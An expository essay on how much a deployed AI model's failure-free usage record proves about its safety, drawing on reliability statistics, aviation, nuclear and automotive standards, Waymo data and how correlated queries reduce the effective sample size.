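# What counts as independent operating exposure for a deployed AI model

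## Operating exposure and what a failure-free record proves

Operating exposure is the amount of real use during which a system could have failed and someone could have observed the failure. Engineers measure it in flight hours for an aircraft engine, in miles for a car, and in demands for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, where a demand is an occasion on which the system had to act. They use these records as statistical evidence. A component that has run for a long time without failing probably has a low failure rate, and the longer the record, the lower the rate they can claim. People now often apply the same reasoning to AI models. They argue that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is safe because it has answered billions of queries from many people without a catastrophe, so any serious flaw should have come to light by now.

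The part about volume is true. OpenAI said ChatGPT received one billion queries a day in December 2024 and later more than 2.5 billion, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. In August 2025 the company said daily messages had passed 3 billion, the most recent total available, which Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* took from CNBC. Today's number is almost certainly higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, as Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reported that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Scaling the old total by the growth in users alone gives an estimate of roughly five billion messages a day, but the calculations below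 use the published 3 billion.

Once we define a trial and a failure, we can say fairly exactly how much a record of this size proves.

### Trials, failures and the mix of use

An exposure unit is whatever counts as one trial. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, lists a request, a session, a transaction or a decision as possible units. A conversation of thirty messages can count as thirty trials or as one, so a service can report whichever count is more flattering. For some questions the right unit is a whole model, and a developer that has released ten models then has ten trials, even if those models answered billions of messages.

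Failure also needs a definition, because it is easy to slip from one meaning to another. Srivastava separates failure from harm. A safeguard may stop a failure before it reaches anyone, and harm may come from misuse or from a system working as intended. People who make the argument from volume don't deny that language models give wrong answers every day. Their record is failure-free only in the sense that it contains no catastrophes, so anything it proves applies to catastrophes and not to smaller errors.

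The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn at random from its operational profile, the mix of situations it meets in use and the frequency of each. Suppose a model never gives dangerous advice about cooking, but gives it once in every thousand questions about drug interactions. On a general service where one question in a thousand concerns drug interactions and the rest concern cooking, its failure probability is one in a million. In a hospital pharmacy where half the questions concern drug interactions, the same model's failure probability is one in two thousand. A failure probability therefore describes a system under a particular profile, and means little if the profile isn't given.

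### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every trial has the same failure probability p, and that the trials are independent, meaning that once p is given, the outcome of one trial doesn't change the probability of failure on another. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993, NASA Langley Research Center) starts from the complement, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance of at least one failure in n inputs.

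Now take the record as given and ask which values of p could have produced it. A large p makes a long clean run very unlikely. The usual convention discards every p under which the run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Higher confidence raises the bound only modestly, to about 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%.

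| Independent trials without failure | Highest failure probability still compatible (95%) | Failures per billion queries at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.098, just under 0.10 | 98 million |
| 2,995 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 1.1 trillion (a year at 3 billion a day) | 2.7 in a trillion | 0.003 |

Ruling out a failure probability of one in ten with 95% confidence takes at least 29 trials without a failure, because a system that bad would still pass 28 trials 5.2% of the time. Ruling out one in a thousand takes 2,995. A billion queries without a failure lower the bound to about three in a billion, which is a very small risk for any single user. But at that rate, a service that handles a billion queries a day would fail about three times a day. Such a service could still go a full day without failing. If failures average three a day, about one day in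 twenty has none, and a 95% bound accepts a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong.

The same is true at every scale, because a bound of 3/n allows up to three expected failures in the next n trials, whatever n is. A year without failures is therefore consistent with up to three expected failures the next year at the same traffic, or six if traffic doubles. That would be an excellent result for spelling mistakes, but it gives no reassurance about an event that kills thousands of people. A larger user base does not help, because it adds future trials as well as past ones.

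"95% confidence" is also a weaker claim than it seems. It means that if the true failure probability were worse than the bound, the system would have had no more than a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system meets the bound, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before testing.

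### Why very low failure rates resist proof

Aviation engineers met this difficulty decades ago. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). This limit is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that if one system failed at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft carries many systems.

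They then asked what a failure-free test could show about software held to this standard, and preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who has watched the software run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

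Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after a failure-free year the chance of a second is even, and the chance of ten more is one in eleven. The observer needs 10⁹ hours of failure-free running, or about 114,000 years, to make the median time to failure 10⁹ hours. Even the example fleet would fall short. A 0.1 probability of failure over the fleet's service, at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, implies about 10⁸ hours of flying. That is thirty years of service by a thousand aircraft, which would then be due for retirement, and if none of them failed it would still supply only a tenth of the evidence.

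Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a different method. They calculated the expected wait for a single failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the wait is 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it is still 114 years, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. They concluded that, in general, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes more than 10⁸ hours of testing.

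Strong prior belief in a system's reliability can shorten the failure-free test it needs, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong that belief must be. In their general formula, the observer's prior acts much like a stock of failure-free hours credited to the system before the test begins. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, has to supply nearly all of the remaining 999,000 hours from prior belief, so the test contributes almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini looked for grounds for such belief in proofs of correctness, a good development process and a series of small improvements to a trusted design, and judged that all of these together would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

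The classic limit applies less directly to a service that handles a billion queries in eight hours, because the limit comes from a shortage of trials. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year wait shrinks to 1.32 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Two decades after their original work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had ever proposed a fixed numerical limit. They agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought the weak points would now be the test equipment and the means of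 deciding whether an output was correct.

So volume does help, and per query the record of a large chatbot is far better than anything available in 1993. But the number of failure-free messages required grows with the traffic. Suppose society would tolerate one catastrophe per century from a service that answers 3 billion messages a day, or roughly 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per message. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 330 trillion failure-free messages, which is three hundred years of the same traffic. This is the aircraft problem again in different units. The calculation also assumes that messages are independent trials, which they may not be.

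### The conditions behind the bound

Each step of the derivation rests on something that the service has to supply.

The formula (1 − p)^n for the chance of a failure-free run of n queries assumes that outcomes are independent. If every outcome instead matched the one before, that chance would be 1 − p at any length, and a billion queries would provide no more information than one. Real traffic lies somewhere in between, and statisticians express the lost information as a smaller effective sample size. Salako and Zhao give the usual justification for assuming independence, which is that demands are rare and the software and its surroundings in effect reset between them. A chatbot that begins each conversation with a blank memory arguably meets the reset condition, but its demands are hardly rare and all go to the same model. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment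 "extremely optimistic", since software whose failures cluster can be very likely to pass a long test even when its failure probability is undesirably large.

Using the same p for the past and the future assumes that the operational profile has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. People also change what they ask of a model as they learn what it can do. In OpenAI's 2026 data, within six months of signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, so an operational profile may be out of date six months after it is measured.

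A record of zero failures is meaningful only if someone would have noticed any failure that occurred. In a laboratory, a test program checks each answer against a known correct one, but in a chat service most answers are never checked. If a model helps a user plan a crime and the user leaves satisfied, the query is recorded as a success.

The system must also stay the same throughout the period of operation. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure probability changes over time, testers must estimate a whole curve instead of a single number, which takes more testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can reduce reliability by an unbounded amount, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure arising from it. For an AI service, Srivastava treats the model and its surrounding prompts, tools, permissions,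 data and safeguards as one configured system, and ties each piece of evidence to a particular configuration. ChatGPT's billions of messages a day are spread across several models and a steady series of updates, so the failure-free record of any single configuration is much shorter than the total.

### Three claims that one record might support

The narrowest claim is that the current system has a catastrophic failure probability below some figure on queries like those it has already received. The zero-failure bound addresses this claim. Where the conditions hold, even approximately, the claim can be strong, and it shouldn't be dismissed just because people overstate it.

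Much of the public argument depends on a broader claim, that the model will be as safe on other traffic, such as in a hospital or with control of a company's bank account. The bound doesn't support that claim, because it was computed for one profile and the failures that matter may occur in a part of the other profile that the record barely covered. Safety engineers consider this elementary. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the American aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings, not in its code. The developer of a general-purpose model typically does not know what those surroundings will be.

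For a claim about the next model, the unit of exposure is the model, not the query, so the record is smaller. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed a close parallel, a development method that has produced n successful products out of n. If we start from ignorance and treat the products as independent trials with the same chance of success, the expected probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer with five safe models, that is 6/7, or about 86%; with ten, it is 11/12, or about 92%. They called these assumptions probably optimistic, because a new product is seldom similar enough to the old ones and no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists. The result is weaker still for AI models, because a success in their calculation is a product that really met its reliability requirement, whereas all anyone knows about a retired model is that no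 catastrophe came to light while it was in service.

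## How aviation, nuclear power and road vehicles count service experience

Industries that run many copies of one machine usually add up the operating time of all the copies. If a thousand aircraft each fly for an hour, the manufacturer records a thousand flight hours and treats them much like a thousand hours flown by one aircraft. This is reasonable for some kinds of failure but misleading for others.

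### Random faults and design faults

A random hardware fault, such as a worn bearing, a cracked solder joint or moisture in a connector, arises in one copy of a part. Wear in one aircraft doesn't cause wear in another, and each aircraft has its own history of climates, loads and maintenance. For a given failure rate, the copies therefore behave very nearly like independent trials, so a thousand aircraft give a thousand samples of the part.

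A design fault, which safety standards call a systematic fault, exists in every copy from the start. Software has only this kind of fault, because code doesn't wear out. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new flight-control program contains a dangerous mistake. Installing it in a thousand aircraft still gives only one draw from that chance, because either every copy has the mistake or none does.

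The fleet's hours are still some evidence, because they give the mistake more chances to cause a failure. If the program fails only when a certain sensor gives a false reading, and sensors go wrong separately on each aircraft, a thousand aircraft will encounter that situation a thousand times as often as one would. The zero-failure bound can then use the fleet's total hours. But if the program mishandles a particular calendar date, every aircraft reaches that date together, and a year of flying tests each date only once, however large the fleet. Even the hours of a single aircraft may not be separate trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft that flies into violent weather, which puts its control systems under increasing stress.

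### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, an update of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s, entered airline service in May 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157. By then airlines had nearly 400 MAXs, which had made roughly half a million flights in total.

Both accidents began with a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. A program called MCAS relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly push the nose down when that angle seemed too high. Every aircraft with MCAS had this flaw, even though the sensor fault that triggered it was in only one aircraft each time.

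The 737 MAX flew for 17 months without a fatal accident before its first crash, but that record was too short to rule out an aircraft far worse than its predecessors. Earlier generations of the 737 had about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights. By its second crash, the MAX had had two fatal accidents in half a million flights, or four per million. Even if all those flights had been free of accidents, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of six per million, which is above the MAX's actual rate and thirty times the rate of the older aircraft. Much of the confidence in the MAX came from the record of the older 737s, which didn't have MCAS.

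After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, estimated that the fleet would suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came more than four months after the first.

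Lorenzo Strigini, whose 1993 analysis with Littlewood appears above, described the general problem in a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, which Chambers (2025) quotes at length in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Most types of large airliner have turned out to have low accident rates. It is hard to tell at certification whether a new type will be like them or will be one of the rare types in which many passengers die before anyone corrects the design. The hours flown by one type are weak evidence about this, because the relevant sample is the small set of airliner types.

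### Reactor-years

The nuclear industry pools its experience in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The world's commercial reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Analysts estimate an accident rate by dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years, and both numbers are open to dispute.

In 2012 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four reactor meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or one per 3,625 reactor-years. But the three Fukushima reactors melted down because one earthquake and tsunami cut off their cooling. If we count Fukushima as a single accident, the same history gives one accident per 7,250 reactor-years. Both counts are valid, but the four meltdowns are relevant to how much radioactive material escapes, and the two accidents to how often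 such disasters begin. An analyst who treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent evidence will report an uncertainty interval that is too narrow.

Critics of pooling also object that it mixes different reactor designs. The Chernobyl reactor could become unstable at low power in a way that most Western reactors can't, so the safety record of either type is weak evidence about the other. Operators have also changed their plants after each major accident, so some of the pooled experience comes from equipment and procedures that no longer exist. But if an analyst excludes every reactor that differs from the one in question, hardly any experience is left. Pooling works much better for pumps, valves and emergency generators, which exist in large numbers and fail often enough for operators to measure the failure rate directly.

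### What the written rules require

Several engineering standards let a manufacturer use service history as evidence of safety. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, a manufacturer can argue that a component is "proven in use" by showing, from operating experience with a specific configuration, that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The component must have a clearly restricted and specified function, and its past conditions of use must be the same as or close to the planned ones. Wide use and long service are not enough without documentation of where the component ran and how it failed.

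Part 7 of the standard has an annex of non-mandatory guidance on the statistics. It lists five prerequisites for a system that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The test demands must have the same distribution as demands in real operation, the runs must be statistically independent with respect to the cause of failure, there must be an adequate way to detect any failure, there must be more than 100 tests, and none may fail. These are close to the conditions behind the zero-failure bound, and the required numbers of tests come from the same formula.

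Under the proven-in-use clause of ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, a carmaker may add together the observation periods of all specimens of the same part, but a specimen counts only after it has been in use for longer than an average vehicle drives in a year. This prevents a carmaker from building up the total with a very large number of nearly new cars.

| Standard and highest safety level | Record required with no failures | Confidence |
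|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, system that acts on demand | 300,000 demands | 95% |
| IEC 61508, system that acts on demand | 460,000 demands | 99% |
| IEC 61508, continuously operating system | 3 billion hours | 95% |
| ISO 26262, vehicle part | 1.2 billion hours | 70% |

The automotive figure is lower than the 3 billion hours only because it accepts less confidence. Both correspond to a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but at 70% confidence the multiplier is 1.2 instead of 3. Carmakers can reach the lower figure in three years with a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year. But adding up hours across cars treats a design fault as if it arose separately in each one. That is fair for faults triggered by individual driving conditions, but it overstates the evidence against faults that would affect all the cars at once.

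Aviation is more reluctant to count service experience. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, accepts service history as an alternative way to meet some of its safety objectives. According to an older FAA research report, manufacturers increasingly wanted to use service history so that they could reuse software written for other domains or certified for less critical work in aircraft. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study that the FAA sponsored but didn't adopt as policy, turned the current guidance into a series of questions. These include whether the part number has changed, whether the software has the same inputs and outputs in the new installation, whether it runs in the same operating modes, and whether data arrive in the same range and at the same rate. A single unfavorable answer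 should lead the applicant to reconsider the evidence. The study found that most paths through these questions end with the service history being of no use, and gave this as a major reason why applicants seldom rely on it.

They also proposed a simpler method, which ties a minimum period of service to the safety level of the whole system. It is more practical because it needs much less detail about the software's internal workings, but more of the argument then depends on the length of the record.

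UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses field data to test the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. The developer chooses measurements that would reveal a mistake in the argument, and has to revise it if field results cross the thresholds for those measurements. Reaching a particular mileage does not earn approval. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), the standard encourages operational evidence, but the usual practice after a change is to reuse all of the old evidence or discard all of it.

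### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest parallel to AI models, because a company installs the same software driver in every vehicle. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

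They also calculated how far a fleet that does have fatal accidents must drive to estimate its fatality rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. The relative uncertainty of a count shrinks with the inverse of its square root, so the estimate requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

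Derek Jones, another participant in the mailing-list exchange that Chambers quotes, called the 400-year figure silly because it assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the same distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test driving could justify putting the cars on the road. Jones was asking whether cars already in mass use had proved safe enough. I think both are right, and the difference matters for AI because the large record becomes available only after the public has taken the risk.

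Waymo, Google's sister company, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation. That calculation applies only if nobody died, however, and Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of deaths alone. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives 170.7 million miles through December 2025 in Waymo's first four areas, which implies that the fleet added about 92 million there in the next six months. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take about 46 more years, though the fleet is growing.

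The evidence is strong for less rare events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The published rates imply three serious crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 58. Waymo computes its 95% intervals with an exact Poisson method, a standard way to handle counts of rare events. This method gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for three crashes, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if we take the benchmark as exact. For crashes with any injury, about 183 against a predicted 1,024, the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%.

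The total hides how unevenly the evidence is spread:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Serious crashes, Waymo | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
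| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

The expected numbers and the chances are calculated from Waymo's published rates. Waymo's chart shows a 100% reduction for both Atlanta and Los Angeles. The Los Angeles result is convincing, but in Atlanta a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had a clean record about one time in seven.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data for others to check. When Waymo can't get the police report on a crash, it marks the severity as unknown, which leaves a small gap in detection. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally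 report to the police, over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because the rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

The comparison is weakest on software, because Waymo regularly changes its driving software but pools every release in its figures. Waymo says that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers on earlier devices, such as automatic emergency braking, routinely pooled data from several manufacturers. It also says that the pooled figures measure the overall effect of its service, while a separate review decides whether each new release is fit to drive. That is a fair division, but it means the pooled mileage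 doesn't certify the version now on the road. Suppose a new release were as dangerous as a human driver and covered five million miles before it was replaced. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, we would expect about one such crash, with a 35% chance of none, so the pooled record would barely change.

Insurers face this problem when they set prices. Jang argues that each release changes the risk abruptly, and that even a large total is spread thinly across versions, cities and periods. His model therefore gives each city's own record a "credibility weight" between 0 and 1, and gives the rest to the average of the other cities. With data on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, the weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so every city's estimate relied more on the other cities than on its own record. The weights depend partly on his assumptions about how much cities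 differ. He had to tighten those assumptions because a looser version gave predictions for new cities that were too wide to be useful.

A single event can also affect many cars in a fleet at once, which total mileage does not show. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco stopped many Waymo cars.

### Which of these rules a language model could meet

ChatGPT could quickly meet the numerical thresholds in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. At 3 billion messages a day, it receives the 300,000 demands that IEC 61508 requires in about nine seconds. Its 1.2 billion weekly users would supply the 1.2 billion hours that ISO 26262 requires in a week if each spent one hour with the service. Whether this use counts as service experience therefore depends on the standards' other requirements.

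- **The same distribution of demands.** A chat service can meet this for its own traffic over a short period, but not for a new product.
- **Independent runs.** Every answer comes from the same weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior, so a chat service meets this only in part.
- **Detection of failures.** Most chat services fail here, because nobody checks most of the answers. A car crash, by contrast, leaves damage, a report and often a police file.
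- **No failures.** A chat service can meet this only for catastrophes, and then only as far as anyone knows.
- **A restricted and specified function.** A general chatbot can't meet this, because people may ask it for anything. A model that only sorts invoices into twelve categories could.

It is also unclear what would count as a specimen of a deployed model under ISO 26262. If each running copy on a server counts, a copy that never stops passes a car's 400 hours of yearly driving in 17 days. The rule would then be easy to satisfy but would no longer serve its purpose, because copies on servers don't accumulate separate histories as cars do. Users are a better candidate because they bring the variety, but ISO 26262 has no provision for counting them as specimens.

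The aviation questions are harder to answer for a general model than for a narrow one. A hospital that builds a product on a chatbot's model will probably change the instructions, the connected tools and the kind of input, and any of those changes would make the old record less relevant. A company that keeps both the model version and the product fixed could answer the questions well, but few do this because developers update and retire models often. Chambers takes the strictest view, that changing even one parameter of a neural network invalidates all claims based on its safe operating hours. He goes too far if he means that the old hours are no evidence at all, but he is right that they can't count automatically for the changed network.

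UL 4600's approach is the most attainable. A developer can name in advance the failures that would undermine its safety case, measure how often they occur in deployment, and revise the case when a measurement crosses its threshold. The approach works without a specified function or an unchanging model, as long as the developer can detect the failures.

A comparison like Waymo's would also need a benchmark. Waymo's case is persuasive because human drivers have serious crashes often enough to measure the rate, so the 58 expected crashes can be compared with the three that occurred. A developer could measure human error rates in medical advice or computer code and make a similar comparison. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no human rate to compare with, and the expected number of events in the record so far may be well below one.

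## How dependence between queries reduces the evidence

For a claim about one chatbot, its billions of queries can count as many trials even though the same weights produce every answer. Similarly, a thousand tosses of a bent coin are independent trials of that coin, although every toss shares the bend, because the bend is what the tosses measure. The dependence that reduces the evidence comes from how queries reach the model.

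### The case for counting every query

Suppose a language model's weights and the mix of traffic it serves don't change. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same input well one time and badly the next. The per-input failure probability q(x) is the chance that any single answer to input x is a failure. For most inputs q(x) is presumably zero or close to it, and for a few it may be large.

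If a query is picked at random from the traffic and the model answers it once, the chance of a failure is p, the average of q(x) over the traffic, with common queries counting for more. A second query picked without regard to the first also fails with probability p, whether or not the first one failed. A billion queries picked this way are therefore a billion independent trials of this model on this traffic, and the bound of 3/n applies in full. This is true even if a single flaw causes all of the failures, because p already includes the flaw's effect.

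The argument is sound as long as the queries are sampled independently. A laboratory can arrange that by drawing prompts at random from a fixed collection, but users send their queries in clusters.

### How much real traffic repeats itself

Repeated queries reduce the evidence when they share a source, such as one person, one program or one news story, because another month would have brought different sources. Repetition alone does not reduce it. If one in a thousand queries is consistently about how to boil an egg, independently drawn queries will often repeat that question and still be independent.

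Companies that run models measure how much text repeats across prompts because repetition saves them money. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the service can reuse its stored calculations for that opening. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied one-day records from two Alibaba services, one for consumers and one for businesses whose programs call the model. With unlimited storage, Alibaba could have reused calculations for 62% of the text in the consumer record and 54% in the business record. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes Alibaba's software for running models, reports reuse rates of up to 80–90% in chat, coding and customer service.

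These figures overstate how often people ask the same question. In the business record, 97% of the reuse came from single requests, and Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to system prompts, the instructions that a developer's program sends with every request. In the consumer record, most of the reused text comes from earlier in the same conversation, which the service sends to the model again with each new message.

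Semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question means nearly the same as an old one, give a closer measure of how often questions repeat. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives hit rates of 55% for code generation, 45% for questions about programming interfaces, 12% for chat and 6% for medical questions. That comes to about a third of all queries in its mix of traffic, though the numbers are round enough to look like estimates. When the cache answers a query, the model doesn't run, so the query isn't a trial of the model.

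Queries that differ in wording can still depend on each other. If a company's template includes an instruction to leave out warnings, the model may leave out a vital one in its answer to every request built on that template. Some programs in the business record sent more than ten requests a second. In a conversation, the model rereads its own earlier answers, so if it accepts a false premise in the second message, it will probably still accept it in the third. In the consumer record, 47% of text-chat requests continued an earlier conversation.

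In the business record, 15% of users sent 90% of the requests, and in the consumer record, 19% sent half. Almost all the reuse was between requests from the same user, so the user is a natural group for measuring dependence.

In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a much longer record from a platform that hosts thousands of models. From April 2025 to April 2026 the platform received 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, an average of about 19,400 each, but most users sent few and a small number sent a great many. In most requests, either almost none or almost all of the prompt repeated earlier text. The argument for counting every query requires a steady mix of traffic, but the mix changed during the year as prompts grew longer and answers shorter.

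Grouping queries by user can also overstate the dependence between them. Nixon and colleagues suggest that some of the heaviest accounts are automated applications or proxy services, and a proxy that forwards queries from thousands of people supplies far more variety than one person would.

### Many answers to one prompt

Researchers sometimes repeat a prompt on purpose. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) had four models answer each of about 90 prompts up to 100 times at a given setting. The prompts came from 18 risk categories, such as fraud and weapons, with five from each. Another language model judged the answers. Broadwater treats every answer as an independent trial, calls this a "practical approximation", and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if the answers are correlated.

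For any one prompt x, a hundred fresh answers are close to a hundred independent trials of q(x), and they expose failures that a quick test misses. A model that fails on a prompt one time in a hundred will pass all three of three tries 97% of the time, but will pass all of a hundred tries only 37% of the time. All four models had fewer failure-free prompts after repeated sampling than after three answers.

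The hundred answers carry very little information about other prompts, however. Broadwater tested one model, Google's small Gemma 3N, in both phases of the study, with different prompts from the same risk categories. It failed in 5.5% of its answers in the first phase and 19.5% in the second, both at temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next word. Raising the temperature to 1.0 in the first phase, which makes the answers much more random, increased the failure rate only to 7.6%. If both phases counted failures in the same way, the choice of prompts affected the failure rate far more than the randomness of the answers did.

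Dependence between answers to the same prompt widens the margin of error. Gemma failed on 19.5% of its 9,000 answers in the second phase. If those answers were independent trials, the margin would be 0.8 percentage points. If the 90 prompts are the trials, it is about 8 points. The larger margin is probably closer to the truth, because at temperature zero a model gives much the same answer each time. Broadwater found that collecting more than 20 to 50 answers per prompt added little precision, as we would expect if the number of prompts sets the limit. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater did account for the grouping of answers by prompt, by resampling whole prompts to calculate the margins.

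Sampling more answers per prompt also can't explain one of the study's main contrasts. Gemma scored 0.978 on a benchmark-style scale with three answers per prompt, but its failure rates over a hundred answers per prompt imply a score of about 0.88. Over the same prompts, both sample sizes estimate the same average, so extra answers should make the estimate more precise without moving it much. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the way Broadwater combined the scores.

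### The effective number of trials

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For n queries, with m from each user, ρ is 0 if it makes no difference who sends a query, and 1 if each user's queries all succeed or all fail. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a query fails given that another query from the same user failed.

If one outcome has variance v, the average of m independent outcomes has variance v/m. For m outcomes from the same user, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of queries by that factor gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information:

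effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose one million users send a thousand queries each, and the correlation ρ between failures in the same user's queries is 0.1. Dependence then reduces the effective number of independent trials by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, from one billion to about 9.9 million. If no query fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in ten million instead of 3 in a billion. We could expect up to 300 failures, instead of three, in a billion queries from a different million users.

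| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size of one billion queries | Zero-failure bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 3 in a billion |
| 0.001 | 500 million | 6 in a billion |
| 0.01 | 91 million | 33 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 9.9 million | 300 in a billion |
| 1 | 1 million | 3,000 in a billion |

A group never counts for more than 1/ρ independent trials, however many queries it sends. At ρ = 0.1, each user counts for at most ten. If a million users each sent 10,000 queries instead of 1,000, the effective sample size would rise only from 9.91 million to 9.99 million, while doubling the number of users would double it. At the same ρ, the users in Nixon and colleagues' record could supply at most about 3.1 million independent trials from their 6.12 billion requests.

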